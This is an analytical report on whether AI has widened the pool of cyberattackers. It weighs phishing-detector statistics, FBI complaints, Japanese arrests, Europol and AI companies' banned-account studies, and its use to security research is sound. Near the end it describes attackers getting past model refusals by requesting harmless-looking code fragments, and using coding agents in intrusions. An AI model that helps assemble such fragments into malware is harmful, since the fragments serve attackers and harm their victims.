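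The table shows what happens if the false-alarm rate rises while the analyst keeps using the 2 per cent rate measured on old mail. AI writes 10 per cent of the emails in every row.

| Actual false-alarm rate | Share flagged | Analyst's estimate of the AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 6% | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 19.2% |

An analyst could report that AI use had nearly doubled when only the human writers had changed.

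The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how far off the Barracuda results could be. For illustration, suppose the detector flagged 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise, and that it catches 80 per cent of AI-written mail. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of human-written mail, the true shares would be about 63 per cent for spam and 15 per cent for business email compromise. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent, they would be about 59 and 6 per cent. The finding that AI writes much of the spam holds in both cases. The figure for business email compromise is less reliable, because false alarms can account for more of a small share.

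Researchers could check for this problem by running the detector on new emails that people write under supervision, because old emails can't be used to test for it.

### Did AI remove a language barrier?

Many argue that AI has widened the pool of phishers because criminals who wrote poor English, or no Japanese at all, can now produce fluent messages. Jackson and colleagues repeat Proofpoint's claim that AI translation probably contributed to a worldwide increase in business email compromise, because it captures regional context and tone as well as grammar.

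Researchers could test this argument by comparing phishing growth across languages. If it is right, phishing should have grown most in languages that few criminals write, such as Japanese or Finnish, and much less in English. Suppose that between 2022 and 2025 Japanese phishing emails rose by 60 per cent and English ones by 10 per cent. Japanese phishing would then have risen about 45 per cent relative to English phishing (1.6 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.45). This comparison would rule out any cause that affected both languages equally, such as a worldwide shortage of free domains, as an explanation for the difference.

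A rise in reported Japanese-language phishing could have local causes other than AI. Phishers might have started using a new kit with ready-made Japanese pages, or a gang might have hired Japanese speakers. A campaign might have encouraged Japanese users to report more phishing, or more people in Japan might have started using online services that phishers can imitate. To favour AI over these explanations, researchers would need to see growth in several less common languages at once, among senders who did not share a kit.

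The main datasets do not allow this comparison. APWG's latest report does not divide its totals by language, and most recipients in the Barracuda data were in countries where English is widely spoken. The closest data in the APWG report cover fraud emails in French that tried to persuade renters to pay through Interac, a Canadian payment service. These made up 9 per cent of the fraud emails that the security company Fortra saw in the second quarter of 2026. The senders also needed to know about Canadian payments, and writing in French was already feasible before AI.

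Older translation software had already lowered the language barrier. *Old School vs. New School*, a study by the software company Splunk, compared phishing emails translated with traditional tools and with generative AI. People who tried to tell which kind of tool had produced a translation were right about half the time. Readers might still have found one version more persuasive, and the researchers noticed that some AI models handled nuance better. But the result makes it harder to argue that many criminals needed a chatbot to translate a phishing email.

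### Who is sending the messages?

A rise in AI-written mail is compatible with all three hypotheses. A newcomer can use AI to write a first convincing email, an experienced spammer can use it to produce more variants, and a skilled fraudster can use it to write personalized messages to thousands of people. Detecting AI-written text does not show which of these senders used it.

If existing senders had kept sending the same number of spam emails by hand and newcomers had sent all the AI-written ones, total spam would have to have roughly doubled for AI to account for 51 per cent of it. APWG's count of phishing sites was only about 3 per cent higher in the second quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2022. The comparison is rough, because phishing sites are not the same as spam emails and the number of messages per site may have grown. Still, the small increase fits better with existing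 senders switching to AI than with many newcomers.

Jackson and colleagues cite a trial in which 54 per cent of recipients clicked on links in spear-phishing emails (messages tailored to one person) that AI had researched and written. Emails by human experts did equally well, while ordinary phishing emails got 12 per cent. An expert could use such a system to save time, and a beginner could use it to match an expert's emails. The trial doesn't show that AI can make a single email more effective than an expert can, but matching experts across thousands of recipients might show that AI extends what attackers can do.

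Real phishing emails are rarely personalised. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a system that writes emails to people based on their social media posts. Its researchers rated 75 to 92 per cent of the AI-written emails as personalised, depending on the model. They also sampled 6,000 real phishing emails from APWG, some of which may have been AI-assisted, and classed about two-thirds as spear phishing. Only 8.6 per cent of those spear phishing emails were personalised. Microsoft likewise attributes most business email compromise in early 2026 to generic messages that took little effort.

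Targeted emails may be underrepresented in such samples, because victims who believe a message do not report it. But the personalised phishing that AI makes easy to produce had not become the norm in these reports.

Infrastructure can sometimes connect messages to the same senders. Fortra saw 88 per cent more wire-transfer fraud attempts in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, and traced much of the increase to one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which operates from Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. The gang sends invoices for executive coaching with a forged email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the target's executives.

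Park and colleagues found a similar concentration in emails that demanded cryptocurrency. They extracted 2,539 different wallet addresses, the account numbers to which victims were told to send money. Only 438 appeared in more than one email, but these accounted for three-quarters of all appearances, and one address appeared in 465 emails. Public transaction records showed that 215 of the addresses had received about $415,000 in total.

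Even so, a wallet address does not identify a person. Each Bitcoin address appeared about four times on average, while nearly every email that demanded Litecoin, another cryptocurrency, had its own address. One sender can generate a new address for each victim, so many of the Litecoin addresses could belong to one person. Phone numbers have the same weakness. Attached PDF files contained 44,344 different numbers, and the ten most common together appeared in only 10.7 per cent of the files with a number, but a single call centre can rent many numbers.

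Researchers could still learn something about who sends phishing by tracking how often addresses, phone numbers and hosting accounts recur from year to year. If most of the activity in 2026 came from infrastructure that phishers had used before 2022, newcomers could account for only a minority of it. If most of it came from new infrastructure, the senders might be new, or they might be existing phishers who had replaced their accounts. Park and colleagues' main collection begins in June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, so it lacks the earlier data this comparison needs.

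## What do police, court and complaint records say about who the attackers are?

Records of offenders should come closer than other sources to showing who the attackers are because an arrest, unlike a wallet address or phone number, links an attack to a person's age, occupation and sometimes a confession. Most official figures, however, come from victims, who rarely know who attacked them. Their reports can help show whether attacks have increased, but only the much smaller set of records on suspects includes anyone's age or skill.

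### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is a website where anyone can report an online crime. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Annual complaints rose 27 per cent between 2020 and 2025. They had nearly tripled between 2015 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

Fraud accounts for 45 per cent of the complaints and almost 85 per cent of the losses. The FBI's "cyber threats" category covers ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. It accounts for 10,153 complaints, 1 per cent of the total. Ransomware complaints rose from 2,825 in 2023 to 3,156 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, increases of 12 and 14 per cent.

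Leak-site trackers reported much faster growth for 2025, between 30 and 58 per cent. Falling ransom payments could explain part of the gap, because victims who refuse to pay are more likely to appear on a leak site but can complain to the FBI whether or not they pay. The two sources also cover different victims, since leak sites list companies worldwide and IC3 leaves out victims who go straight to an FBI field office.

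The FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants through these complaints, close to the 61 new groups that Black Kite counted in the year to March 2026. But the FBI's list of the most reported variants combines INC, Lynx and Sinobi into one entry, where counting by name would give three groups.

The 2025 report also labels some complaints "AI related", and the FBI has no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024.

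| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Labelled "AI related" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Data breach | 3,963 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |

The FBI sorts only 13,496 of the 22,364 labelled complaints by type of crime, so the shares for single types could be somewhat low.

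The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It includes people who lost money on a fake investment in an AI company, even if the fraudster never used a chatbot, but leaves out people who answered a phishing email written by a model unless they suspected it and said so. The FBI notes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how much AI was involved.

Only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, whereas Semperis's survey found that criminals had used AI against 84 per cent of victims. The most likely reason for the gap is that survey respondents are asked about AI, while victims filing a complaint have more pressing things to describe. Neither figure measures how many ransomware attackers used AI.

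Changes in how crimes are reported and recorded can also outweigh changes in crime itself. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36 per cent between 2023 and 2025, from 298,878 to 191,561, but those from people over 60 rose 17-fold, from 2,856 to 48,064. A rise this abrupt looks more like a change in how people complained or how the FBI classified complaints than a shift by phishers towards older people.

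Reports of phishing in Japan are still climbing and reached 2,454,297 in 2025, according to the National Police Agency's yearly report on threats in cyberspace, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026). Under the language-barrier argument, phishing should grow faster in Japanese than in English. But 316,414 of the reports concerned emails that posed as securities firms, part of a wave of attacks on share-trading accounts that spring, so particular campaigns explain some of the total. Phone-based phishing of Japanese companies looks even more like the work of a few groups, because losses surged until April 2025, stopped completely from May to October and surged again in November.

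### How much goes unreported

Surveys can include victims who never reported the attack. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, questioned businesses and charities between August and December 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). According to Solicitors Journal's *Cyber security breaches affecting UK businesses*, 43 per cent of businesses, or about 612,000, had experienced a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Phishing had affected 38 per cent of businesses, about the same as a year earlier.

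Ransomware fell to 1 per cent from 3 per cent in both previous surveys, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, whereas the FBI's complaints and the leak sites show a rise. The estimate rests on few victims, since 1 per cent of 2,000 businesses surveyed would be 20 firms. The survey also ended before ransomware listings reached their record in 2026. Still, if AI had brought large numbers of beginners into ransomware by 2025, small British firms would be natural targets, and the survey shows no sign of this.

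In the same survey, only 40 per cent of businesses reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the organisation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. That could be a bank, an insurer or an IT supplier, so the police must have heard about fewer. Businesses probably report lesser breaches even less often.

Comparing the survey with the FBI's complaints gives a second, rougher estimate of the share of ransomware attacks that the FBI's count covers. About 14,000 British businesses faced ransomware in a year if the survey's 1 per cent refers to all businesses, or about 6,000 if it refers only to those that had any breach. Either figure exceeds the 3,611 ransomware complaints that the FBI received, although the United States has roughly four times as many businesses with employees. If American firms faced ransomware as often as British ones, the FBI's count would cover 6 to 15 per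 cent of attacks. The true share could be higher, because some survey respondents may have counted attacks that their software blocked.

When so few victims report attacks, a small change in the share who do has a large effect on the number of complaints. If 10 per cent of victims complained in one year and 11.4 per cent in the next, complaints would rise by 14 per cent even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Ransomware complaints rose by that much in 2025.

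### Whom the police catch

Records of suspects have their own version of this problem:

*suspects caught = offenders × chance of being caught*

The second factor depends on how many investigators there are and what their superiors tell them to pursue. It also differs between offenders, because a careless beginner living in the same country as his victim is much easier to catch than a professional in a country that does not extradite.

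Japan publishes the ages of people caught under its law against unauthorised computer access. In 2024, 72 suspects were aged 14 to 19 and 105 were in their twenties, together 68 per cent of about 259 suspects, according to Miyagi Prefectural Police's crime-prevention leaflet *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025). The share was also 68 per cent in 2023, according to Aichi Prefectural Police's *不正アクセス行為者の実態* (2024), so it did not grow as chatbots spread between the two years.

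Few of these cases seem to have required a chatbot or even a program. In 2023, suspects in their teens and twenties exploited weak or badly kept passwords in 55 per cent of their cases and targeted social networks in more than 60 per cent. Aichi's police responded by advising people not to share passwords with friends or partners. Logging in to an ex-girlfriend's account breaks the same law as hacking a company, and the age figures do not separate the two.

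The number of minors caught for this offence is rising, according to the National Police Agency's *令和７年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について* (2026), a summary of youth crime in 2025. AI could be making the offence easier to commit, but the increase could also be part of a general rise in the number of minors caught for crimes. The number caught for ordinary crimes has risen for four years in a row, both in total and relative to the number of young people, while the rate for adults has stayed roughly flat.

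Japanese police solved a record 15,108 cybercrime cases in 2025. One suspect can account for several cases, and the total includes any crime for which a computer network was essential. Nearly a fifth of the cases fell under the law against moving criminal proceeds. Police effort also affects the total. Between September 2024 and March 2025, a national cyber unit and 15 regional forces traced cryptocurrency payments for stolen credit card details and caught 20 people, aged from their teens to their fifties. Without that campaign, most of the 20 might not have entered the statistics. The national unit gained a new section in April 2025, which could raise future totals.

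Arrests in India also depend on police priorities. The FBI and Indian police have worked together since 2022 against call centres that defraud Americans, and in 2025 they carried out 13 joint operations with about 175 arrests. By subtraction from the FBI's running totals, there were 14 operations and about 300 arrests in the previous three years combined. The yearly number of operations more than doubled, which is enough to explain the rise in arrests from about 100 a year to about 175.

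Young attackers also did serious damage before generative AI was available. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of online crime, describes a loose network called The Com, whose members are mostly children between 8 and 17. Some appear to have links to LAPSUS$, a group that started in 2021. It broke into Microsoft, Samsung and Nvidia by tricking staff, taking over phone numbers and recruiting insiders, which took nerve and persuasion more than programming skill. British police arrested several LAPSUS$ members in 2022.

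Arrest statistics can leave out the youngest offenders. Japan's table of arrests by age starts at 14, and police there sent a 13-year-old online gambler to a child guidance centre but arrested older suspects.

### Suspects who used AI

The National Police Agency's report on 2025 describes several suspects who used generative AI. These cases are better evidence than any percentage because investigators could question the suspects.

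In January 2025 a 17-year-old high school student sent about 7.24 million unauthorised commands to the server behind the app of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. He obtained about 7.25 million sets of membership data and shut down some of the app's functions. He had made his program with ChatGPT and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). He obtained roughly one set of data per command, which suggests that the program requested members' records one at a time. Such a program is simple to write once someone has found the flaw.

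The police account does not cover what he could do before he used ChatGPT, or whether he or the model found the flaw. His remark about vulnerabilities suggests an existing interest in hacking. The case is a clear example of AI widening the pool of attackers if he could not already program; otherwise, it shows AI speeding up a capable teenager. A second suspect, also in high school at the time, denies part of the allegations. The first suspect was still before a juvenile court when police arrested the second in July 2026, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026).

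In another case, three boys aged 14 to 16 used other people's logins to break into a mobile operator's system, took out phone contracts in the victims' names and planned to sell the resulting eSIMs (digital SIM cards). They had met through online games and made their program with generative AI, according to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025). The scheme also depended on illegally obtained logins and on the operator asking existing customers for only a login and password when they ordered another line. Two 16-year-olds later copied the scheme, and the police do not mention AI in that case.

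In the third case, an unemployed 36-year-old man and others ran phishing pages that imitated a large online shop. He used generative AI to modify the pages. Phishing kits could already supply such pages, so AI may have saved him money or effort without letting him do anything new.

AI also helped an existing fraud business overcome a language barrier. In May 2025, Indian police, working with their Japanese counterparts, arrested six suspects over a scam in which a fake virus warning persuades victims to phone for technical support. The group had used generative AI to choose targets, create the pop-up warnings and translate into Japanese. An analyst who looked only at Japanese complaints would think new attackers had appeared, although the group was new only to Japan.

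These few cases show that minors can commit serious computer crimes with AI's help, but not that the number of such minors has grown. Police did not systematically record AI use before generative AI existed, and earlier teenagers used scripts from forums in much the same way. The cases also come from one country whose police have made AI a priority, so investigators there may be more likely to ask about it.

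Japan's police agency makes a cautious judgement about AI, writing that it is thought to give people without expertise easier access to information they could use in attacks. The agency is more definite about ransomware-as-a-service, a business model that predates ChatGPT. It reports that this model lets people without advanced skills carry out attacks, and that the range of ransomware attackers is visibly broadening as a result.

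### What Europol's assessment rests on

Europol claims that more accessible AI tools allow criminals to "lower the barrier to entry". It gives no figures for how many people have entered cybercrime this way, and it describes its information as mainly qualitative. Its evidence is mainly intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025, together with its specialists' knowledge, other reports and open sources. Major investigations mostly concern established networks, so a student who breaks into one company with a chatbot's help would rarely appear in them. Europol's material is therefore better suited to showing how organised criminals use AI than whether AI has brought in new attackers.

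Europol reports that fraud groups use generative AI to write scripts for call-centre staff, to help with coding and to run voice bots that screen victims before a person takes over the call. The ransomware group DragonForce offers affiliates an analysis of stolen files, along with tailored letters and call scripts, although Europol does not attribute this service to AI. All of this would raise the output of people who were already criminals.

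Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. It attributes the growth to rivalry, police action and new technology, including leaked ransomware code and AI tools that help assemble it. It found that administrators and affiliates overlap noticeably between brands, so the number of people has probably grown less than the number of brands.

Newcomers could also get started without AI. Europol writes that public ransomware programmes let almost anyone sign up. It also says that followers of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian network that floods websites with traffic until they stop working, are not necessarily technically skilled. In July 2025, police notified more than 1,000 of the network's supporters that they could be legally liable. That is a far larger group of low-skilled participants than the handful of AI users in the Japanese cases, and they needed only to support a cause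 and use a tool that somebody else had built.

### From offence to statistic

Figures are published some time after the attacks they count, which limits what any of these records can show about recent AI. The table gives the dates in five Japanese cases. The last case, which did not involve hacking, shows how long a more complicated investigation can take.

| Suspects | Offence | Arrest | Delay |
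|---|---|---|---|
| Three boys, eSIM fraud | May to August 2024 | January to February 2025 | 5 to 9 months |
| Man of 36 and others, phishing pages | June to November 2024 | June 2025 | 7 to 12 months |
| First suspect, internet cafés | January 2025 | December 2025 | 11 months |
| Second suspect, internet cafés | January 2025 | July 2026 | 18 months |
| Four people, laundering the proceeds of fraud | October 2023 | September 2025 | 23 months |

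Arrests can come months after an attack even when the victim reports it promptly. Bandai Namco Filmworks told police about an intrusion into its streaming service in November 2025, and police arrested a boy in June 2026 and again in July, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026).

Publication takes longer still. Japan released its 2025 figures on unauthorised access on 12 March 2026 (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Status of Occurrence of Acts of Unauthorized Access*, 2026). Europol's assessment for 2025 followed on 28 April (Riehle, *IOCTA 2026*, 2026), and DSIT published its survey on 30 April.

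The latest arrest figures cover January to December 2025. With delays of 5 to 18 months between offence and arrest, the offences date from roughly July 2023 to July 2025, when criminals had chatbots and, towards the end, the first coding agents. With the same delays, someone who took up a coding agent in January 2026 and attacked a company that month would be arrested between June 2026 and July 2027. Arrests made in 2026 should appear in Japan's figures in March 2027, and those made in 2027 should appear in March 2028.

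The delay also distorts the picture of who uses a new tool. Suppose 100 beginners and 100 professionals start using the same AI system in January. Police eventually catch 20 of the beginners, after eight months on average, and 10 of the professionals, after two years on average. At the end of the first year, nearly everyone arrested will be a beginner. Counting arrests at that point would make it look as if AI mainly helps beginners, although equal numbers of each group used it. The Japanese cases may partly reflect this, since teenagers who attack companies in their own country are among the easiest suspects to find.

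### Compulsory reports

New laws will reduce underreporting by victims. Since 30 May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with a yearly turnover above A$3 million to report ransom payments to the government within 72 hours. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets reporting deadlines of 72 hours for serious incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments. It applies to organisations covered by its implementing rule, in sectors such as energy and health care.

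Payment reports would fill the main gap in leak sites, which mostly list victims who refuse to pay. If groups listed every victim who refused, and every victim who paid reported it as the law requires, adding reported payments to listed victims would give the total number of attacks. Even incomplete payment reports would help show whether listings rose because there were more attacks or because fewer victims paid.

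The laws will add less information about the attackers. Victims will still rarely know who attacked them, and Australia's turnover threshold excludes the small firms that a beginner could most easily break into. Australia's reports also start two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, too late to compare with the period before chatbots. But they cover the seven months before coding agents spread widely on criminal forums, around January 2026, so monthly payment counts could show whether anything changed after that.

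## What do AI companies learn from the accounts they ban?

Arrest records can show that a suspect used AI, but they cover few people and appear long after the attack. AI companies' records cover more people and are available sooner. When someone asks Claude or ChatGPT for help with malware, the company can read the request and the reply. If the user works through a coding agent, the company can also read the commands the agent ran.

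Companies can also use logs to judge how much a user knows. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Chinese-language operators who discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic but then used a simple fixed key. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated.

The logs don't show what the same person would have managed without the model. A beginner who is stuck and an expert in a hurry may type the same question. In another case, OpenAI could see a Russian-speaking operator collecting pieces of malware code but could not verify what happened to them next. In the four-factor product, logs therefore mostly cover the preparation of attempts and contain little about success.

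### The 832 accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic published a systematic analysis of such logs, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covered 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done with Claude and matched every action to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that sorts specific techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under 14 broader aims called tactics. They identified 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

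Most users wanted help with preparation.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network, while 560 used it to write malware. The 54 matter more to the hypothesis that AI has widened the pool of attackers, because malware was already easy to buy.

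The mix of techniques changed little, and the median account used AI for 16 techniques in each half of the year. Phishing fell by 8.6 per cent and tool development by 12 per cent, while account discovery (listing the users of a system already under attack) rose by 8.9 per cent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, interprets these shifts as a move towards the later stages of attacks, which used to require technical knowledge.

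The share of accounts that the company itself rated medium risk or higher changed much more, rising from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers who use AI are becoming more numerous and more dangerous "without requiring the actors themselves to become any more skilled". This conclusion is close to the wider-pool hypothesis.

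### How the risk score works

Each account receives a score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | A model able to give the harmful help, and an interface that can automate it |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible damage, as rated by automatic classifiers and investigators |

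Claude grades the user's technical skill from their prompts and the tools they use. Users get the most interface points for working through the API, which lets other software use the model, or through agentic tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, giving the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit. Multiplication would put the risk at zero because the user has no malicious intent, but the company would still want to know about the conversation.

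Adding up the points makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention. It is less suitable for tracking attackers over time, because much of the score describes the model and the interface. A user who types the same request in March 2025 and March 2026 may score higher the second time simply because the newer model is better at fulfilling it. Guru and colleagues also state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

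A small increase in scores could explain why the share of accounts rated medium or higher rose from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the American telecoms company's annual study of breaches, used an earlier version of the same data, covering 793 accounts up to February 2026. Fewer than 1 per cent of them rated high or critical, so nearly the whole rise consists of accounts that scored medium instead of low. If the scores follow a bell curve, an upward shift of about 0.6 standard deviations is enough to produce the rise. That is six points out of 100, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points.

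Better models or wider use of agents could add six points. So could better detection, since Verizon lists the number of "detection hits" among the signals behind the rating, and the same behaviour can trigger more hits if Anthropic adds a detector. The growth in the most worrying activity is too small to be the main cause of the rise in the share of riskier accounts, which was 22.6 points. Even if all 54 accounts that moved through networks belonged to the second half, they would make up about 13 per cent of it (assuming halves of equal size).

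### Could selection produce the whole rise?

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking, but only those with enough detail to match against the catalogue. If the chance of passing this filter changed during the year, the share of riskier accounts would change even if users behaved as before.

The effect is easiest to calculate in odds, meaning here the number of accounts at medium risk or above divided by the number at low risk. A share of 33.5 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.50, and 56.1 per cent to odds of 1.28, which is about 2.5 times as high. The filter multiplies the odds:

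*odds in the study = odds among all malicious accounts × (chance of keeping a riskier account ÷ chance of keeping a low-risk account)*

If the bracketed term grew 2.5-fold, it would produce the whole rise. The table uses invented numbers, with the same 1,000 malicious accounts in each half.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier accounts | 200 | 200 |
| Low-risk accounts | 800 | 800 |
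| Riskier accounts kept | 80 (40%) | 100 (50%) |
| Low-risk accounts kept | 160 (20%) | 80 (10%) |
| Riskier share of the study | 33% | 56% |

The filter is twice as likely to keep a riskier account as a low-risk one in the first half, and five times as likely in the second. A smaller change in the filter would explain only part of the rise. If this ratio had grown 1.5-fold rather than 2.5-fold, the second-half share would have been 46 per cent under the first-half filter, leaving a real increase of about 12 points.

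Anthropic's enforcement changed during this period. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. The July update of the same page (Anthropic, 2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, so they do not measure hacking. But a nearly eightfold jump in six months makes it hard to assume that detection stayed the same, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk.

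It is less clear whether changes in the filter raised or lowered the riskier share. More automatic detection probably catches more minor cases, which would lower that share and hide part of a real increase. But an agent working inside a victim's network leaves a much longer record than a request for a single script. As hacking moved to agents, more of the riskier accounts would have had enough detail to enter the study.

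Users can also leave. If 60 per cent of the low-risk users had moved to another company's model while everybody else stayed, the share would again have risen from 33 to 56 per cent. OpenAI found something similar when the Chinese-language hackers asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Departures could also bias the result the other way, because running a downloaded model takes some skill and the more capable users may leave first.

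As with npm publishers, one person can also hold several accounts. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts that apparently belonged to one Russian-speaking malware developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) includes an extreme case from outside hacking, in which Anthropic accused a Chinese AI company of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay requests to Claude. If the people behind the riskier accounts had gone from one account each to an average of two and a half, perhaps because Anthropic kept banning them, this too would have produced the whole rise. The Next Web's article also mentions a political hacker who used stolen API keys, which means the account belonged to a victim.

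Guru and colleagues base their claim that attackers are becoming more numerous on the growing share of riskier accounts, but that share can grow even while the total number of accounts shrinks. The published totals are only weak evidence about the number of attackers. The first 11 months of data included 793 accounts, or about 72 a month, and the twelfth month added 39. If the number of attackers were growing rapidly, the last month should have been larger than average, although Anthropic may not have finished investigating its most recent bans.

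Some of the rise is probably real, since criminals were adopting coding agents in the same months and there was a small shift towards work inside networks. But the 1.7-fold increase in the riskier share does not measure how much more dangerous attackers have become.

### Does skill still separate the dangerous accounts from the rest?

Guru and colleagues also argue that an attacker's skill has become a poor guide to the risk. They removed the skill grade from the score, so that skill wasn't compared with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. This means skill accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. The least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled on about 20.

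The grades are uncertain because Claude infers skill from a conversation in which it did much of the work. A beginner's session can look expert if Claude chooses the tools, and an expert who delegates may type short, careless prompts. Such errors weaken any correlation. If half of the variation in the grades were error, the measured correlation of 0.28 would correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.40 (0.28 ÷ √0.5).

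Selection can further weaken the apparent link between skill and serious harm. In a hypothetical population of 100 skilled and 100 unskilled users, 60 of the skilled and 30 of the unskilled attempt something seriously harmful, so skill doubles the risk. The company bans all 90 and has good records on them. The other users did something minor. The company has good records on half of the 40 skilled ones (20 users), because their requests were specific, but on only a tenth of the 70 unskilled ones (7 users), because their requests were vague. In the resulting dataset, 60 of 80 skilled users (75 per cent) and 30 of 37 unskilled users (81 per cent) attempted serious harm, so skill appears to make no difference or even to reduce the risk.

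One of the study's results looks like an effect of this kind of selection. The scoring gives more points for agentic tools than for the chat window, yet accounts that used only the chat window had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from those that used only agents. The chat-only users may have made up the difference with points for intent or impact, which could mean that they had to do something more alarming to enter the dataset. There may also have been too few of them to detect a difference, since 80 per cent of the accounts had used Claude Code.

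Guru and colleagues also found that removing the skill grade leaves the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, so the high scores do not depend on the grade. This result was almost inevitable, because the grade is one of four inputs to a component worth 35 points.

Even a true correlation near zero would describe how worrying an account looked, not whether its owner could carry out an attack. The failed "vibe coded" attacks that the NCSC described would presumably have scored high on intent, interface and possible impact. A more direct test would be to count how many of the 54 accounts that used AI inside a network belonged to people with little skill, and how many of those people made any progress. Guru and colleagues write that more low- and mid-skill users were doing live operations in the second half, but they give no figure.

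### Comparing the accounts with real breaches

Verizon compared the data with two outside benchmarks. The first concerns the higher-ceiling hypothesis. MITRE lists known malicious programs and the techniques each one uses, so Verizon could count how many existing programs already did what the banned users wanted. The median was 55 programs, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

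This is good evidence that most of the AI use was routine, but the method is poor at spotting exceptions. A hacker who uses a model to find an unknown flaw in a firewall would fall under the same catalogue heading, for exploiting exposed systems, as someone who copied a ten-year-old exploit. The catalogue also has no entry for an agent that carries out a sequence of attack steps by itself. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score of 100 to the operators of a spying campaign that used such an agent, although they had used only 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts.

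Verizon also writes that AI puts techniques within reach of less sophisticated attackers. But dozens of programs were already available for the typical technique, so AI's contribution must have been to help people find, adapt or understand the code.

The second comparison is with Verizon's own collection of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, and exploiting software flaws 32 per cent. But the share of breaches that began with phishing has barely moved in several years, and it should have grown if AI made phishing much more effective. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write decent English without making their messages more successful.

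A share is not a sensitive test, though, because phishing's share would stay the same if AI had doubled every kind of break-in. Exploited flaws did grow, and became the most common way in, at 31 per cent of breaches. Attackers using AI to write exploits could explain that, but so could slower repairs. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the most critical known flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median organisation had 50 per cent more of them to fix. Verizon also cannot connect any banned account to any breach.

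### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI publishes case studies instead of statistics. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks involved in activities such as scams, propaganda and hacking. OpenAI (2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", and found no evidence that its models had given anyone a new offensive capability. The models refused openly malicious requests, so users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

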